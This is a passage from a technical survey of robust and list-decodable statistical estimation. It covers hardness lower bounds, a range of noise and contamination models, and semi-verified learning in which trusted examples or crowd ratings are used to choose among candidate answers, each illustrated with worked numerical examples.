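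Their method extends to points on a line or in another subspace of fixed dimension, where it searches for a few samples that are nearly linearly dependent. In regression, however, the inliers fill a hyperplane. A subset would need more than d inliers to reveal it, and finding such a subset by random sampling takes exponential time, as with RANSAC. Jia and Vijayaraghavan note that the problem of a single hidden direction is still believed to be hard.

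### Sum-of-squares lower bounds

Statistical query bounds do not generally cover sum-of-squares programs, which give some of the best guarantees for means and regression. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) proved a bound for programs that search for the hidden direction. Let k be the first degree at which the moments of A and N(0, 1) differ. Under mild conditions on A, and with noticeably fewer than d^(k/2) samples, programs of degree up to about √(log d/log log d) cannot rule out a hidden direction when the data are pure Gaussian noise.

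This lower bound applies to list-decodable mean estimation with error of order α^(-1/k). It is nearly tight for the hidden-direction problem, since a simple spectral method succeeds with about d^(k/2) samples.

The bound rules out every fixed degree once d is large enough, but the permitted degree grows very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is about 2 for d = 10,000 and about 6 for d = 10¹⁰⁰.

### Reductions from cryptography

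A reduction from a standard hardness assumption would apply to all efficient algorithms, not just one class. The main candidate is the assumption that *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of solving linear equations modulo an integer when the right-hand sides contain small errors. Much of lattice-based cryptography relies on this assumption.

In 2021, Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang connected lattice problems to the problem of finding hidden directions. According to *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025), their result rules out polynomial-time density estimation for mixtures of about √(d log d) or more Gaussians in d dimensions, if standard lattice problems are hard. In 10,000 dimensions, that is about 300 components. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan later gave a direct reduction from learning with errors (LWE) that gives stronger results.

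In these reductions, A is essentially a row of narrow, equally spaced Gaussians, which is a noisy version of the distributions that LLL can handle. The noise makes LLL fail, and if the assumption holds, it makes the problem hard for every efficient algorithm.

The reductions depend on this particular distribution A. Diakonikolas and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no similar reduction was known for the distributions used in list-decodable mean estimation, and that LWE might not be the right starting point. Researchers have had more success with halfspaces, which are yes-or-no rules defined by a hyperplane. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) includes them among the learning problems with LWE-based hardness results, and *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends such results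 to halfspaces through the origin with Gaussian data.

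## How random noise differs from arbitrary corruption

The lists in earlier sections are necessary because outliers can look like inliers. If some of the corruption is random, the outliers may not be able to look like inliers, and a single answer can then be correct even when most of the examples are bad. Whether this happens depends on which part of the data is random.

### Labels replaced by coin flips

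Suppose a rule classifies every input as yes or no, and fair coin flips replace 80% of the labels in a dataset. The other 20% are clean, so α = 0.2. Half of the coin flips are right by chance, so only 40% of the labels are wrong. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied this model, *random classification noise*, in 1988.

A classifier that is wrong on a fraction e of the inputs disagrees with the noisy labels on a fraction

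0.6e + 0.4(1 − e) = 0.4 + 0.2e.

The true classifier disagrees with 40% of the labels, and one that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs disagrees with 42%. The noise shrinks every such difference to a fifth of its noise-free size, but the true classifier still disagrees with the fewest labels. Sampling error falls like 1/√n, so detecting a difference one fifth as large takes about 25 times as much data. In general, the noise multiplies the data required by 1/α², and a single classifier remains the best for any α above zero.

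An adversary who controls the same 80% of the labels can prevent this by setting a quarter of them to the opposite of the true label and choosing the rest by coin flip. Half of the labels are then wrong at every input, so they contain no information. Every classifier remains possible, so even a short list does not help.

*Massart noise* lies between these two cases. The adversary may flip any labels it chooses within a random subset of the data. If this subset contains less than half of the examples, the true label is still the more common one at each input. Recovery becomes impossible once the adversary corrupts more than half of the labels, as Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2023) note in *Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions*.

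### When the adversary controls whole examples

Under *malicious noise*, the adversary chooses both the inputs and the labels of the false examples. Suppose a fraction η of the examples are outliers and two classifiers disagree on a fraction p of the inputs. The adversary can place all its examples among those inputs and label them according to the wrong classifier. If η = (1 − η)p, false examples are as frequent there as genuine ones. With 10% outliers, no learner can distinguish two classifiers that disagree on a ninth of the inputs, however much data it has. With 50% outliers, the same is true even if the classifiers disagree on every input.

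Huber's model has the same limitation for means. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that outliers can make two distributions look identical if their total variation distance is at most η/(1 − η). When η = 0.1, two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0.28 apart meet this condition. Any estimate is therefore at least 0.14 from one of the two means, however large the sample, which equals the median's worst-case error.

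An estimator is *consistent* if its error tends to zero as the sample size grows. Huber's adversary can prevent consistency without seeing the inliers, even when outliers are rare. When α is at most 1/2, it also forces the algorithm to return a list.

### Regression noise independent of the input

In linear regression with an intercept b, each label is y = ⟨w, x⟩ + b + ξ. The noise ξ is *oblivious* if it is independent of x. Suppose ξ is zero with probability α and otherwise follows any distribution, even one too heavy-tailed to have a mean.

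Requiring the noise to be independent of x rules out the coin-flip example in which every coordinate of x could explain the labels. If w = e_i in that example, the noise is y − x_i. It is never negative when x_i = −1 and never positive when x_i = 1, so it depends on x.

Subtracting one example from another removes the intercept:

y − y′ = ⟨w, x − x′⟩ + (ξ − ξ′).

The new noise ξ − ξ′ is symmetric, since swapping the two examples reverses its sign, and it is zero with probability at least α². If a candidate u predicts too large a difference for some pair, the observed difference falls below the prediction with probability at least (1 + α²)/2, which is 50.5% for α = 0.1. Because this is slightly more than half, w has a smaller expected absolute error than any other vector, so minimizing the sum of the absolute errors over many pairs recovers w.

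If x is already symmetric around zero, the pairs are unnecessary. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, minimize the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. They count an example as clean if its noise is at most 1 in absolute value. For x from N(0, I) and n at least a constant times d/α², the squared error is of order

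d/(α²n).

In 10,000 dimensions with α = 0.1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁸ examples, ignoring constants. Ordinary regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1 needs about 10⁶, which is again fewer by a factor of 1/α².

They also give a simpler algorithm that takes about nd operations, whereas the exponent of n grows with 1/α in the algorithms for arbitrary outliers. For each coordinate j, the simpler algorithm takes the median of y_i/x_ij over all examples i. Each ratio equals w_j plus an error divided by x_ij, and this second term is symmetric around zero because x_ij is equally likely to be positive or negative. The algorithm then subtracts the resulting predictions from the labels and repeats these steps on fresh examples.

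For non-Gaussian inputs, d'Orsi and colleagues require that no small group of examples dominate any direction. If only a few examples had a nonzero value in some coordinate, the noise could spoil all of them.

### The intercept may still need a list

Once w is known, the residuals y − ⟨w, x⟩ equal b + ξ. A fraction α of them equal b and the rest are arbitrary, so finding b is one-dimensional mean estimation, which requires a list of candidates when α is at most 1/2.

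The 2023 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues extends this analysis to labels of the form g(⟨w, x⟩) + ξ plus Gaussian noise, where g is a known function that never decreases. Pairs of samples no longer help, because the difference between two values of g isn't a function of x − x′. Another vector u can still be mistaken for w only if, for some constant A, g(⟨u, x⟩) is nearly g(⟨w, x⟩) + A on most inputs. If every such u is close to the truth, their algorithm returns one answer. Otherwise, it returns a list of polynomial length.

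The algorithm eliminates the other candidates by testing whether their residuals are independent of the input. Under the true w, the share of residuals below any cutoff is the same in every region of the input space. A candidate that is not a shifted copy of the truth predicts too much in one region and too little in another, relative to any shift. At a suitable cutoff, the shares in these two regions differ by at least α.

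Optimization has the same ambiguity. *First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise* (Diakonikolas, Park and colleagues, 2024) studies minimizing a function f by querying its gradient. Each returned gradient contains ordinary random error plus oblivious noise that is zero with probability at least α. If f(x) = x² and the oblivious noise is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, the returned values are 2x − 2, 2x and 2x + 2. If f(x) = (x − 1)² and the noise is 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability, the returned values are the same. The minimum is at 0 in the first case and at 1 in the second, so no algorithm that gives only one answer can be guaranteed to find it.

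However, the algorithm can still estimate how the gradient changes from one point to another. If there were no ordinary random error, the median difference between replies at two points would equal the true change in the gradient, by the same symmetry as for pairs. The algorithm therefore needs list-decodable mean estimation only at its starting point. With ten candidates for the first gradient, it follows ten paths and updates each one using the estimated changes. Making a new list of ten candidates at each of 100 steps could produce 10¹⁰⁰ paths.

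With random error of variance σ², the median difference can be wrong by order σ/√α. The algorithm reduces this error to order cσ, but the number of replies grows like (C/α)^(2/c) for some constant C. The paper also proves the converse reduction, that any algorithm for this optimization problem solves list-decodable mean estimation with the same kind of noise.

### False points with Gaussian noise of their own

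In *mean-shift contamination*, also known as noise-oblivious contamination, the adversary chooses only the center z of each outlier, and the outlier is then drawn at random from N(z, I). This model fits large-scale testing, such as a comparison of thousands of genes. Results for unaffected genes follow a Gaussian with an unknown center, while the result for each affected gene is shifted by its own amount.

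With unlimited data, deconvolution can remove the Gaussian noise and recover the distribution of the centers. A fraction α of the centers lie exactly at μ. If α exceeds 1/2, no other point can have as many, so μ is the only possible answer.

The barrier at 1/2 remains, since the earlier example with two equal Gaussian clusters is a case of mean-shift contamination. But the list can be much more accurate than with arbitrary outliers. At most 1/α points can each hold at least a fraction α of the centers, so in principle a list of about 1/α entries can achieve an error that tends to zero.

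Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, prove the one-dimensional result without recovering all the centers. For a frequency ω, they map each data point X to the point at angle ωX on a circle of radius 1 and average these points. For a sample from N(m, 1), the average is the point at angle ωm, multiplied by e^(−ω²/2). They divide by this factor to remove the noise, after which the inliers contribute α times the point at angle ωμ and the outliers contribute a vector of length at most 1 − α.

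Suppose a candidate lies at distance δ from μ. At ω = π/δ, the candidate and μ correspond to opposite points on the circle. The result lies in one disk of radius 1 − α if μ is the true mean, and in another disk of the same radius if the candidate is. The centers of the disks are 2α apart, so the disks are disjoint exactly when α is greater than 1/2.

Dividing by e^(−ω²/2) also magnifies the sampling error. At δ = 1, the factor is about 139, so the test needs on the order of 20,000 samples. At δ = 0.5, the factor is 4 × 10⁸ and the test needs about 10¹⁷ samples. For a constant fraction of outliers, the required sample size grows exponentially in 1/ε², where ε is the target error.

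Kotekal and Gao prove that consistency is possible if and only if inliers outnumber outliers by a margin that grows faster than √n. With a million points, this margin should be well above 1,000, so 490,000 outliers are allowed, since they leave a margin of 20,000. Under Huber's model, consistency requires the fraction of outliers to tend to zero.

Two earlier results overcome the barrier by restricting the false centers. If all of these lie to the right of μ, then μ is the leftmost center, and it can be estimated consistently for any fixed α above zero. If the false centers are spread smoothly, their contribution fades at high frequencies, leaving only that of the inliers. Tony Cai and Jiashun Jin used this to estimate μ even when most of the data are outliers.

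### The Fourier method in high dimension

In d dimensions, applying the one-dimensional test in every direction takes exponential time. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, gave the first efficient algorithm, which tolerates up to 49% outliers:

1. Subtract a rough estimate of μ from every point.
2. Average the matrices xxᵀ over the data, with weights that fall exponentially with ‖x‖², and correct for the Gaussian noise. A group centered at m then contributes roughly mmᵀe^(−γ‖m‖²) for a small constant γ, so distant groups hardly count.
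3. Keep only the directions in which the resulting matrix is large. Contributions from different groups cannot cancel, so the remaining error of the rough estimate lies almost entirely in these directions.
4. Repeat until about 1/ε² dimensions remain, then search them exhaustively.

The algorithm needs about d/ε² + 2^(O(1/ε²)) samples, apart from lower-order factors, and its running time is polynomial in that number.

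The exponential term comes from the Gaussian. For a Laplace distribution with variance 1, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the factor is 2/(2 + ω²) instead of e^(−ω²/2). At δ = 0.5, the circle test then needs about 430 samples instead of 10¹⁷. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of this factor largely determines how many samples are needed for a general noise distribution. For noise uniform on an interval, on the order of 1/ε samples are enough. If the factor is zero above some frequency, no amount of data can reduce the error below a certain limit.

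In *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms*, Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues (2026) treat the circle averages as a signal in ω. After the division, each center contributes a pure wave whose frequency is the center's position. Their algorithm finds these waves along several nearly parallel directions. The centers appear in the same order along each direction, so the algorithm can match the waves and solve linear equations for the centers. It also separates mixtures of Laplace distributions in polynomial time when their means are much closer together than Gaussian means could be.

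To estimate a mean, the algorithm looks for one strong wave and treats the outliers as a disturbance. This requires the fraction of outliers to be below some unspecified constant. For Laplace noise, the sample size is polynomial in d and 1/ε. For Gaussian noise in many dimensions, it is 2^(O(d/ε²)) according to the 2026 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues, so the 2025 algorithm needs far fewer samples in that case.

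### Samples that can only go missing

People with depression are more likely to return incomplete questionnaires, so the missing answers are not a random selection. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) study a model of such data in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*. An adversary sees each sample x from N(μ, I) and hides it with a probability that may depend on x but never exceeds 1 − α. The adversary cannot add or alter samples, and the algorithm is given the number of missing samples.

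A single answer is possible for every α above zero. At α = 0.1, a strong adversary can keep only the largest tenth of the samples, but this adversary must leave at least a tenth of the samples visible, on average, at every value of x. It can therefore change the density by a factor of at most 10. Far enough into the tail, the densities of two Gaussians with different means differ by more than that. For means 0 and 1, the ratio exceeds 10 beyond x = 2.8, where at least 0.36% of all samples are visible if the mean is 1 and at most 0.26% if it is 0.

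The information needed is in the tails, so high accuracy is expensive. An error of ε takes about

d/(αε²) + exp((log(1/α)/ε)²)

samples, up to constants, including one in the exponent. The known method with this sample size takes time exponential in d. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a faster algorithm that uses moments of degree up to order (log(1/α)/ε)², but its sample size is d raised to a power of that order. Their statistical query lower bound shows that, for fixed α, an exponent of order 1/ε² is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors, unless the algorithm makes exponentially many queries.

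When most samples may be affected, the faster algorithm first uses list-decodable mean estimation to produce a list of candidate means, then compares them in a tournament. It can choose a single candidate because the noise model allows only one answer.

### Corrupted responses with clean inputs

The 2026 regression paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues combines clean Gaussian inputs with adaptively corrupted labels. At each input x, a fraction η of the labels come from an arbitrary distribution that the adversary can choose based on x.

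For small η, the error can still fall to zero because large inputs limit the damage. With 10% outliers, the adversary can hide a difference of 0.28σ between two predictions, where σ is the standard deviation of the clean noise. At x = 1, this conceals a difference of 0.28σ between two slopes, but at x = 3 only 0.09σ. An estimator that uses the examples with large |x| therefore does better, and more data contain larger inputs. The best possible error is of order

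σ(√(d/n) + η/√log(nη²/d + e)).

For fixed η and d, squaring the number of examples reduces the second term by only about 30%. The guarantee also requires the fraction of corrupted labels to be at most η at every input x. If this bound holds only on average, the adversary can concentrate the corruption on large inputs, and the error stays at order ση.

In high dimension, the optimal estimator has to examine every direction. A statistical query lower bound indicates that polynomial-time algorithms cannot reduce the error below order ση, which ordinary median regression already achieves. If α is at most 1/2, another vector can again fit as many labels as the true one, so a single estimate is not enough.

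The table compares the models. Where one answer requires α above 1/2, the last column refers to that case.

| Noise model | What the adversary controls | One answer for α below 1/2? | Does the error vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Massart | Flips within a random subset of labels | No | Yes |
| Malicious | Whole examples | No | No |
| Huber | The outliers' distribution | No | No |
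| Oblivious regression noise | The noise distribution, independent of x | Yes for the slope, no for the intercept | Yes for the slope |
| Mean-shift, Gaussian | The centers of the false points | No | Yes, slowly |
| Realizable | Which samples to hide, with probability at most 1 − α | Yes | Yes, slowly |
| Adaptive responses | A fraction of the labels at every x | No | Yes for small η, slowly |

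## Choosing the right answer from the list

Sometimes a user wants the whole list, as when the data come from a mixture and each candidate mean may describe a real component. A user who needs a single answer must use information that the untrusted data do not contain, and a few carefully checked examples are often enough.

Charikar and colleagues named this setting *semi-verified learning*. The algorithm receives n untrusted examples, of which αn are inliers, plus q trusted examples from the inliers' distribution. Crowdsourced data and unreliable sensors fit this setting because someone can usually check a few answers or readings by hand. Security is another motivation, because an attacker may control part of a system's training data.

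### Turning lists into answers and back

Suppose a list has m candidates, and a loss between 0 and 1 measures how badly a candidate fits an example. The user computes each candidate's average loss on the trusted examples and picks the lowest. By Hoeffding's inequality, one such average is off by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2qε²). Adding this up over all m candidates shows that

q = ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²)

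trusted examples make every average accurate to within ε with probability 1 − δ. The chosen candidate's expected loss is then at most 2ε above that of the best one. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a list of 10 takes about 380 trusted examples and a list of 1,000 about 610. The trusted examples must be separate from the data that produced the list.

Conversely, a method that needs q trusted examples also yields a list. Draw q random examples from the untrusted data, run the method as if they were trusted, and add its answer to the list. All q are inliers with probability about α^q, so on the order of (1/α)^q repetitions are enough. With α = 0.1 and q = 3, about 4,600 repetitions include a clean triple with probability 99%. (This reduction is informal. It treats inliers from the dataset as if they were fresh examples, although an adversary may have chosen the outliers to suit them.)

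### Ten candidate means

For means, trusted points can decide between two candidates at a time. Chen and colleagues give a test for inliers from N(μ, I) and a list with at least one entry within ε of μ:

1. For every two candidates at least 4ε apart, project the trusted points onto the line through them and average the projections.
2. Declare the candidate on the same side of the midpoint as this average the winner.
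3. Return any candidate that wins all its comparisons.

Let α = 0.1, and suppose the list has ten candidates, one of them within 1.5 of μ. If a rival is 6 units from this good candidate, the midpoint between them is 3 units from each, so the projection of μ onto the line through them lies at least 1.5 units on the good candidate's side of the midpoint. The average of four trusted points has standard deviation 0.5 along this line, so it falls on the rival's side with probability at most 0.135%. With at most nine such rivals, the good candidate wins every comparison with probability at least 98.8%.

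Any other undefeated candidate is then less than 6 units from the good one, so the answer is within 7.5 units of μ. In 10,000 dimensions, the average of the four trusted points would be about 50 units from μ. With 1,000 candidates instead of ten, eight trusted points would give about the same confidence.

If we assume only that the inliers have variance at most σ² in every direction, a majority vote can replace the average. When ε is at least 2σ, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality implies that each trusted point falls on the correct side with probability at least 80%. The chance of a wrong majority then shrinks exponentially with the number of trusted points, so the number required still grows only like log m.

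The final answer can be only about as accurate as the best entry on the list, so Chen and colleagues combine the test with their longer, high-accuracy lists. For a list of length L, on the order of (log L)/ε² trusted points are enough for error ε. Since log L is of order log²(1/α)/ε², this number does not depend on d, whereas using trusted points alone would take about d/ε² of them. For α = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and d = 10,000, that is 85 points compared with 40,000, ignoring constants.

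But constants can reverse this comparison. The test may return a candidate five times as far from μ as the best entry, so guaranteeing a final error of 0.5 requires a list whose best entry is within 0.1 of μ. The first formula then gives 53,000 even if all other constants are 1, and the untrusted data help only in higher dimensions.

The minimum number of trusted points may be lower than the log²(1/α)/ε⁴ used by the method of Chen and colleagues. If q trusted points were enough, the second reduction would give a list of about (1/α)^q entries, which cannot be shorter than the lower bound on L, so q must be at least of order log(1/α)/ε².

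### When one trusted example is enough

The 2016 algorithm of Charikar and colleagues first produces a small ellipse that contains a good parameter. Turning the ellipse into a list requires strongly convex losses. For some other losses, a single trusted example can replace the list.

Suppose the loss depends on the parameter w only through its inner product with the example x, and changes by at most 1 when that inner product changes by 1. The user picks the parameter in the ellipse that best fits the one trusted example. This works if the example's loss is close to the expected loss for every w in the ellipse at once. The gap between the two losses depends on how far w·x is from its average. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument that limits overfitting in the 2016 algorithm applies here too. When x has variance at most σ² in every direction, the largest squared deviation over the ellipse is on average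 at most of order σ²r²/α.

With probability at least 1 − 1/s², the excess loss is therefore at most of order (S + sσ)r/√α. Over the whole ball of radius r, the factor 1/√α would become √d, which is 100 instead of 3.2 when d = 10,000 and α = 0.1. But the new bound is never better than the bound for the ellipse itself, which is not useful for linear classification.

### Ratings from an unreliable crowd

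Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied how to find the best items when most ratings may be dishonest. For example, firms post favorable reviews of their own products, and students who grade each other may collude. There are n raters and n items, and a manager wants the best βn items. At least αn raters are reliable, meaning that their ratings agree with the manager's on average and their errors are independent.

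If α is below 1/2, the manager has to rate some items too. Otherwise, dishonest raters could imitate the reliable ones with the items shuffled, and the manager couldn't tell from the data which group was reliable.

Reliable raters agree on which items are best, so their rows would be identical in a complete table that marks each rater's top βn items. The real table is nearly empty, and two raters seldom rate the same item, so the algorithm cannot compare rows directly. Instead, it fills in the table by convex optimization, limiting the sum of the table's singular values to favor tables with few distinct kinds of rows. Each row may mark only βn items, because a spammer who praises half of all items would otherwise outweigh honest raters who praise a tenth. At most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the reliable one, and the algorithm uses the manager's ratings to choose among them.

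The selected items are on average at most ε worse than the true best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rater must provide on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings, and the manager must provide on the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²). Neither number depends on n, but when α, β and ε all equal 0.1, they are 100 million and 6,900, ignoring constants. Steinhardt and colleagues think the first number could probably be lower. The second is close to the minimum possible when α is at most β.

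### Why four ratings per person can suffice

Meister and Valiant (2018) considered the opposite case in *A Data Prism*, in which a huge number of people each rate only a few items. Suppose every item has a true value of yes or no, and each rater judges r random items. If r = 4, reliable raters make no mistakes, and more than 1/16 of the raters are reliable, then a constant number of trusted values is enough to determine nearly all the others, whatever the remaining raters do.

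Four yes-or-no items have 16 possible answer patterns. If exactly 1/16 of the raters are reliable, the others can make all 16 patterns equally common for every set of four items, and the data contain no information. If more than 1/16 are reliable, the correct pattern always has a share above 1/16. The 16 shares add up to 1, so at least one pattern has a share below 1/16, and the algorithm can rule it out.

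With r items there are 2^r patterns, so the condition is α > 2^(−r), or r > log₂(1/α). If reliable raters err independently with probability p on each item, only a fraction (1 − p)^r of them report the whole pattern correctly. The condition becomes

r > log(1/α)/log(2 − 2p).

For α = 0.1, four items per rater are enough when the error rate is 0% or 10%. Each rater must judge six items when the error rate is 25%, and thirteen when it is 40%.

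Ruling out one pattern in 16 for every set of four items leaves few possibilities overall. An earlier version, which Meister and Valiant released in 2017, shows this with a theorem of David Haussler about collections of yes-or-no answers to n items in which every set of r items lacks some pattern. By the theorem, at most e(r + 1)(2e/ε)^r representatives are enough for every member of the collection to agree with one of them on all but a fraction ε of the items. For r = 4 and ε = 0.05, that is about 1.9 billion representatives, however large n is. Relatively few trusted values can select a good entry from this list, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the list's length, which is only about 21.

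Some errors are unavoidable. If the only excluded pattern is four "no" values, any three items could be "no", and finding them would require checking a constant fraction of all items.

The main drawback is the number of raters required. The 2018 version needs about n^(log(1/α)/log(2 − 2p)) raters for n items, so that every small set of items has enough ratings. For 1,000 items, α = 0.1 and no errors, that is about 10 billion people, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the adversary's answers to each set of items do not depend on which ratings the algorithm collects, the number of raters needed is nearly linear in n.

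List-decodable learning can be useful even when nobody is dishonest. For example, Meister and Valiant suggest paying a few students to rate products, then using their ratings to extract students' preferences from an old survey that did not record who was a student.

### Removing bad raters with trusted labels

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently named Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg. A majority vote cannot correct such errors. The survey does not test the algorithm that the paper proposes.

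Their aim is to learn a classifier from clean inputs whose labels come from a crowd. A fraction α of the workers are good, meaning that they mislabel any given input with probability at most η. The others may answer arbitrarily. For each input, the algorithm asks several random workers:

1. If a large enough majority agrees, accept its label.
2. Otherwise, obtain a trusted label, exclude the workers who answer this input wrongly, and start again.

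Bad workers and mistaken good workers together make up at most a 1 − (1 − η)α fraction of the pool. If a larger fraction agrees on a label, it must include good workers who are right, so the label is correct. Bad workers can therefore either let the correct label win or expose themselves to a check.

If α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, the limit is 80.2%, and the algorithm requires a majority of about 95% to allow for sampling error. With each trusted label, the algorithm removes at least 2.5% of all workers but only about 1% of the good ones, so the share of good workers rises. Once it reaches 70%, ordinary majority votes are reliable. Repeating this calculation shows that about 40 trusted labels are enough, however many inputs there are.

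The theorem requires η < α/16, because if good workers erred more often, the checks could remove them as fast as bad ones. Earlier work had assumed that good workers never err, which makes the number of trusted labels of order 1/α. For fixed α and η, the method needs only a constant factor more labels from the crowd than learning from clean labels would. Zeng and Shen reduce the number of labels further by also asking workers which of two inputs is more likely to be positive, which is often easier than labeling a single input.

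### A single classifier under heavy contamination

In some problems, a learner can return one answer without any trusted labels. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, study yes-or-no classification under additive contamination, where the adversary chooses both the inputs and the labels of the outliers. Let opt be the smallest fraction of the whole dataset, outliers included, that any classifier of the chosen type gets wrong. Their algorithm returns a single classifier whose error on clean data is at most

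opt/α + ε.

For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are inliers and the best classifier makes 50 mistakes in total. Then opt is 0.5%, and the guarantee is an error of at most 5% plus ε. Dividing opt by α is necessary because all 50 mistakes could be on inliers.

This guarantee is consistent with the impossibility of a single answer, because it gives no information when the data are ambiguous. If half the examples follow one classifier and half follow its opposite on similar inputs, every classifier is wrong about half the time, so opt is about 1/2. With α = 1/2, the bound is then about 100%. The bound is small only if one classifier fits nearly all the data, and such a classifier must also fit nearly all the inliers.

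For simple types of classifier, that observation already proves the guarantee if computing time is unlimited. Finding the best classifier efficiently is the difficult part. The algorithm assumes that clean inputs follow a known kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian, and uses a reference sample of clean inputs without labels. It then filters the dataset:

1. Among low-degree polynomials that are small on average over the reference sample, find the one with the largest sum over the remaining data.
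2. If this sum is small, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a cutoff that far more data points exceed, in absolute value, than the reference sample would predict. Remove those points and return to step 1.

The required excess is a factor of 2/(αε), or 200 for α = ε = 0.1. At most about one in 200 removed points is then an inlier. Since the example has 10,000 points, the filter can remove only about 50 of the 1,000 inliers in this way, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

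After filtering, the algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels by minimizing the total absolute error, and classifies new inputs by whether the polynomial exceeds a cutoff. This works if the best classifier f, with values 1 and −1, has *sandwiching polynomials*, meaning one that is never below f and one that is never above it, with a small average gap between them on clean inputs. The gap is a polynomial, so the filter keeps it small on average over the remaining outliers too. Since f lies between the two polynomials, both are close to f on most of the remaining data. A polynomial that only approximates f on clean inputs would not be enough, because it could be far from f on the outliers, and the filter cannot directly test how far.

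Klivans and colleagues prove that ordinary approximation is insufficient for *monotone functions*, whose value never falls when an input coordinate rises. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and all 1,000 inliers have the label 1. The adversary adds 1,000 random strings with the label −1. Two strings constrain each other only if one is at least as large as the other in every coordinate, and the chance that the dataset contains even one such pair is about one in a million. Some monotone function therefore fits all 2,000 labels, so opt is zero, but the learner cannot tell from the data whether the correct label is 1 or −1. In general, a learner needs a number of examples exponential in the dimension to avoid this problem.

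For a single halfspace and Gaussian inputs, the running time is d raised to a power of order 1/(α²ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors. This time is polynomial in d for fixed α and ε, but the exponent is about a million when both are 0.1. The theorem shows that efficient learning is possible in principle, but it is not evidence of performance on real datasets.
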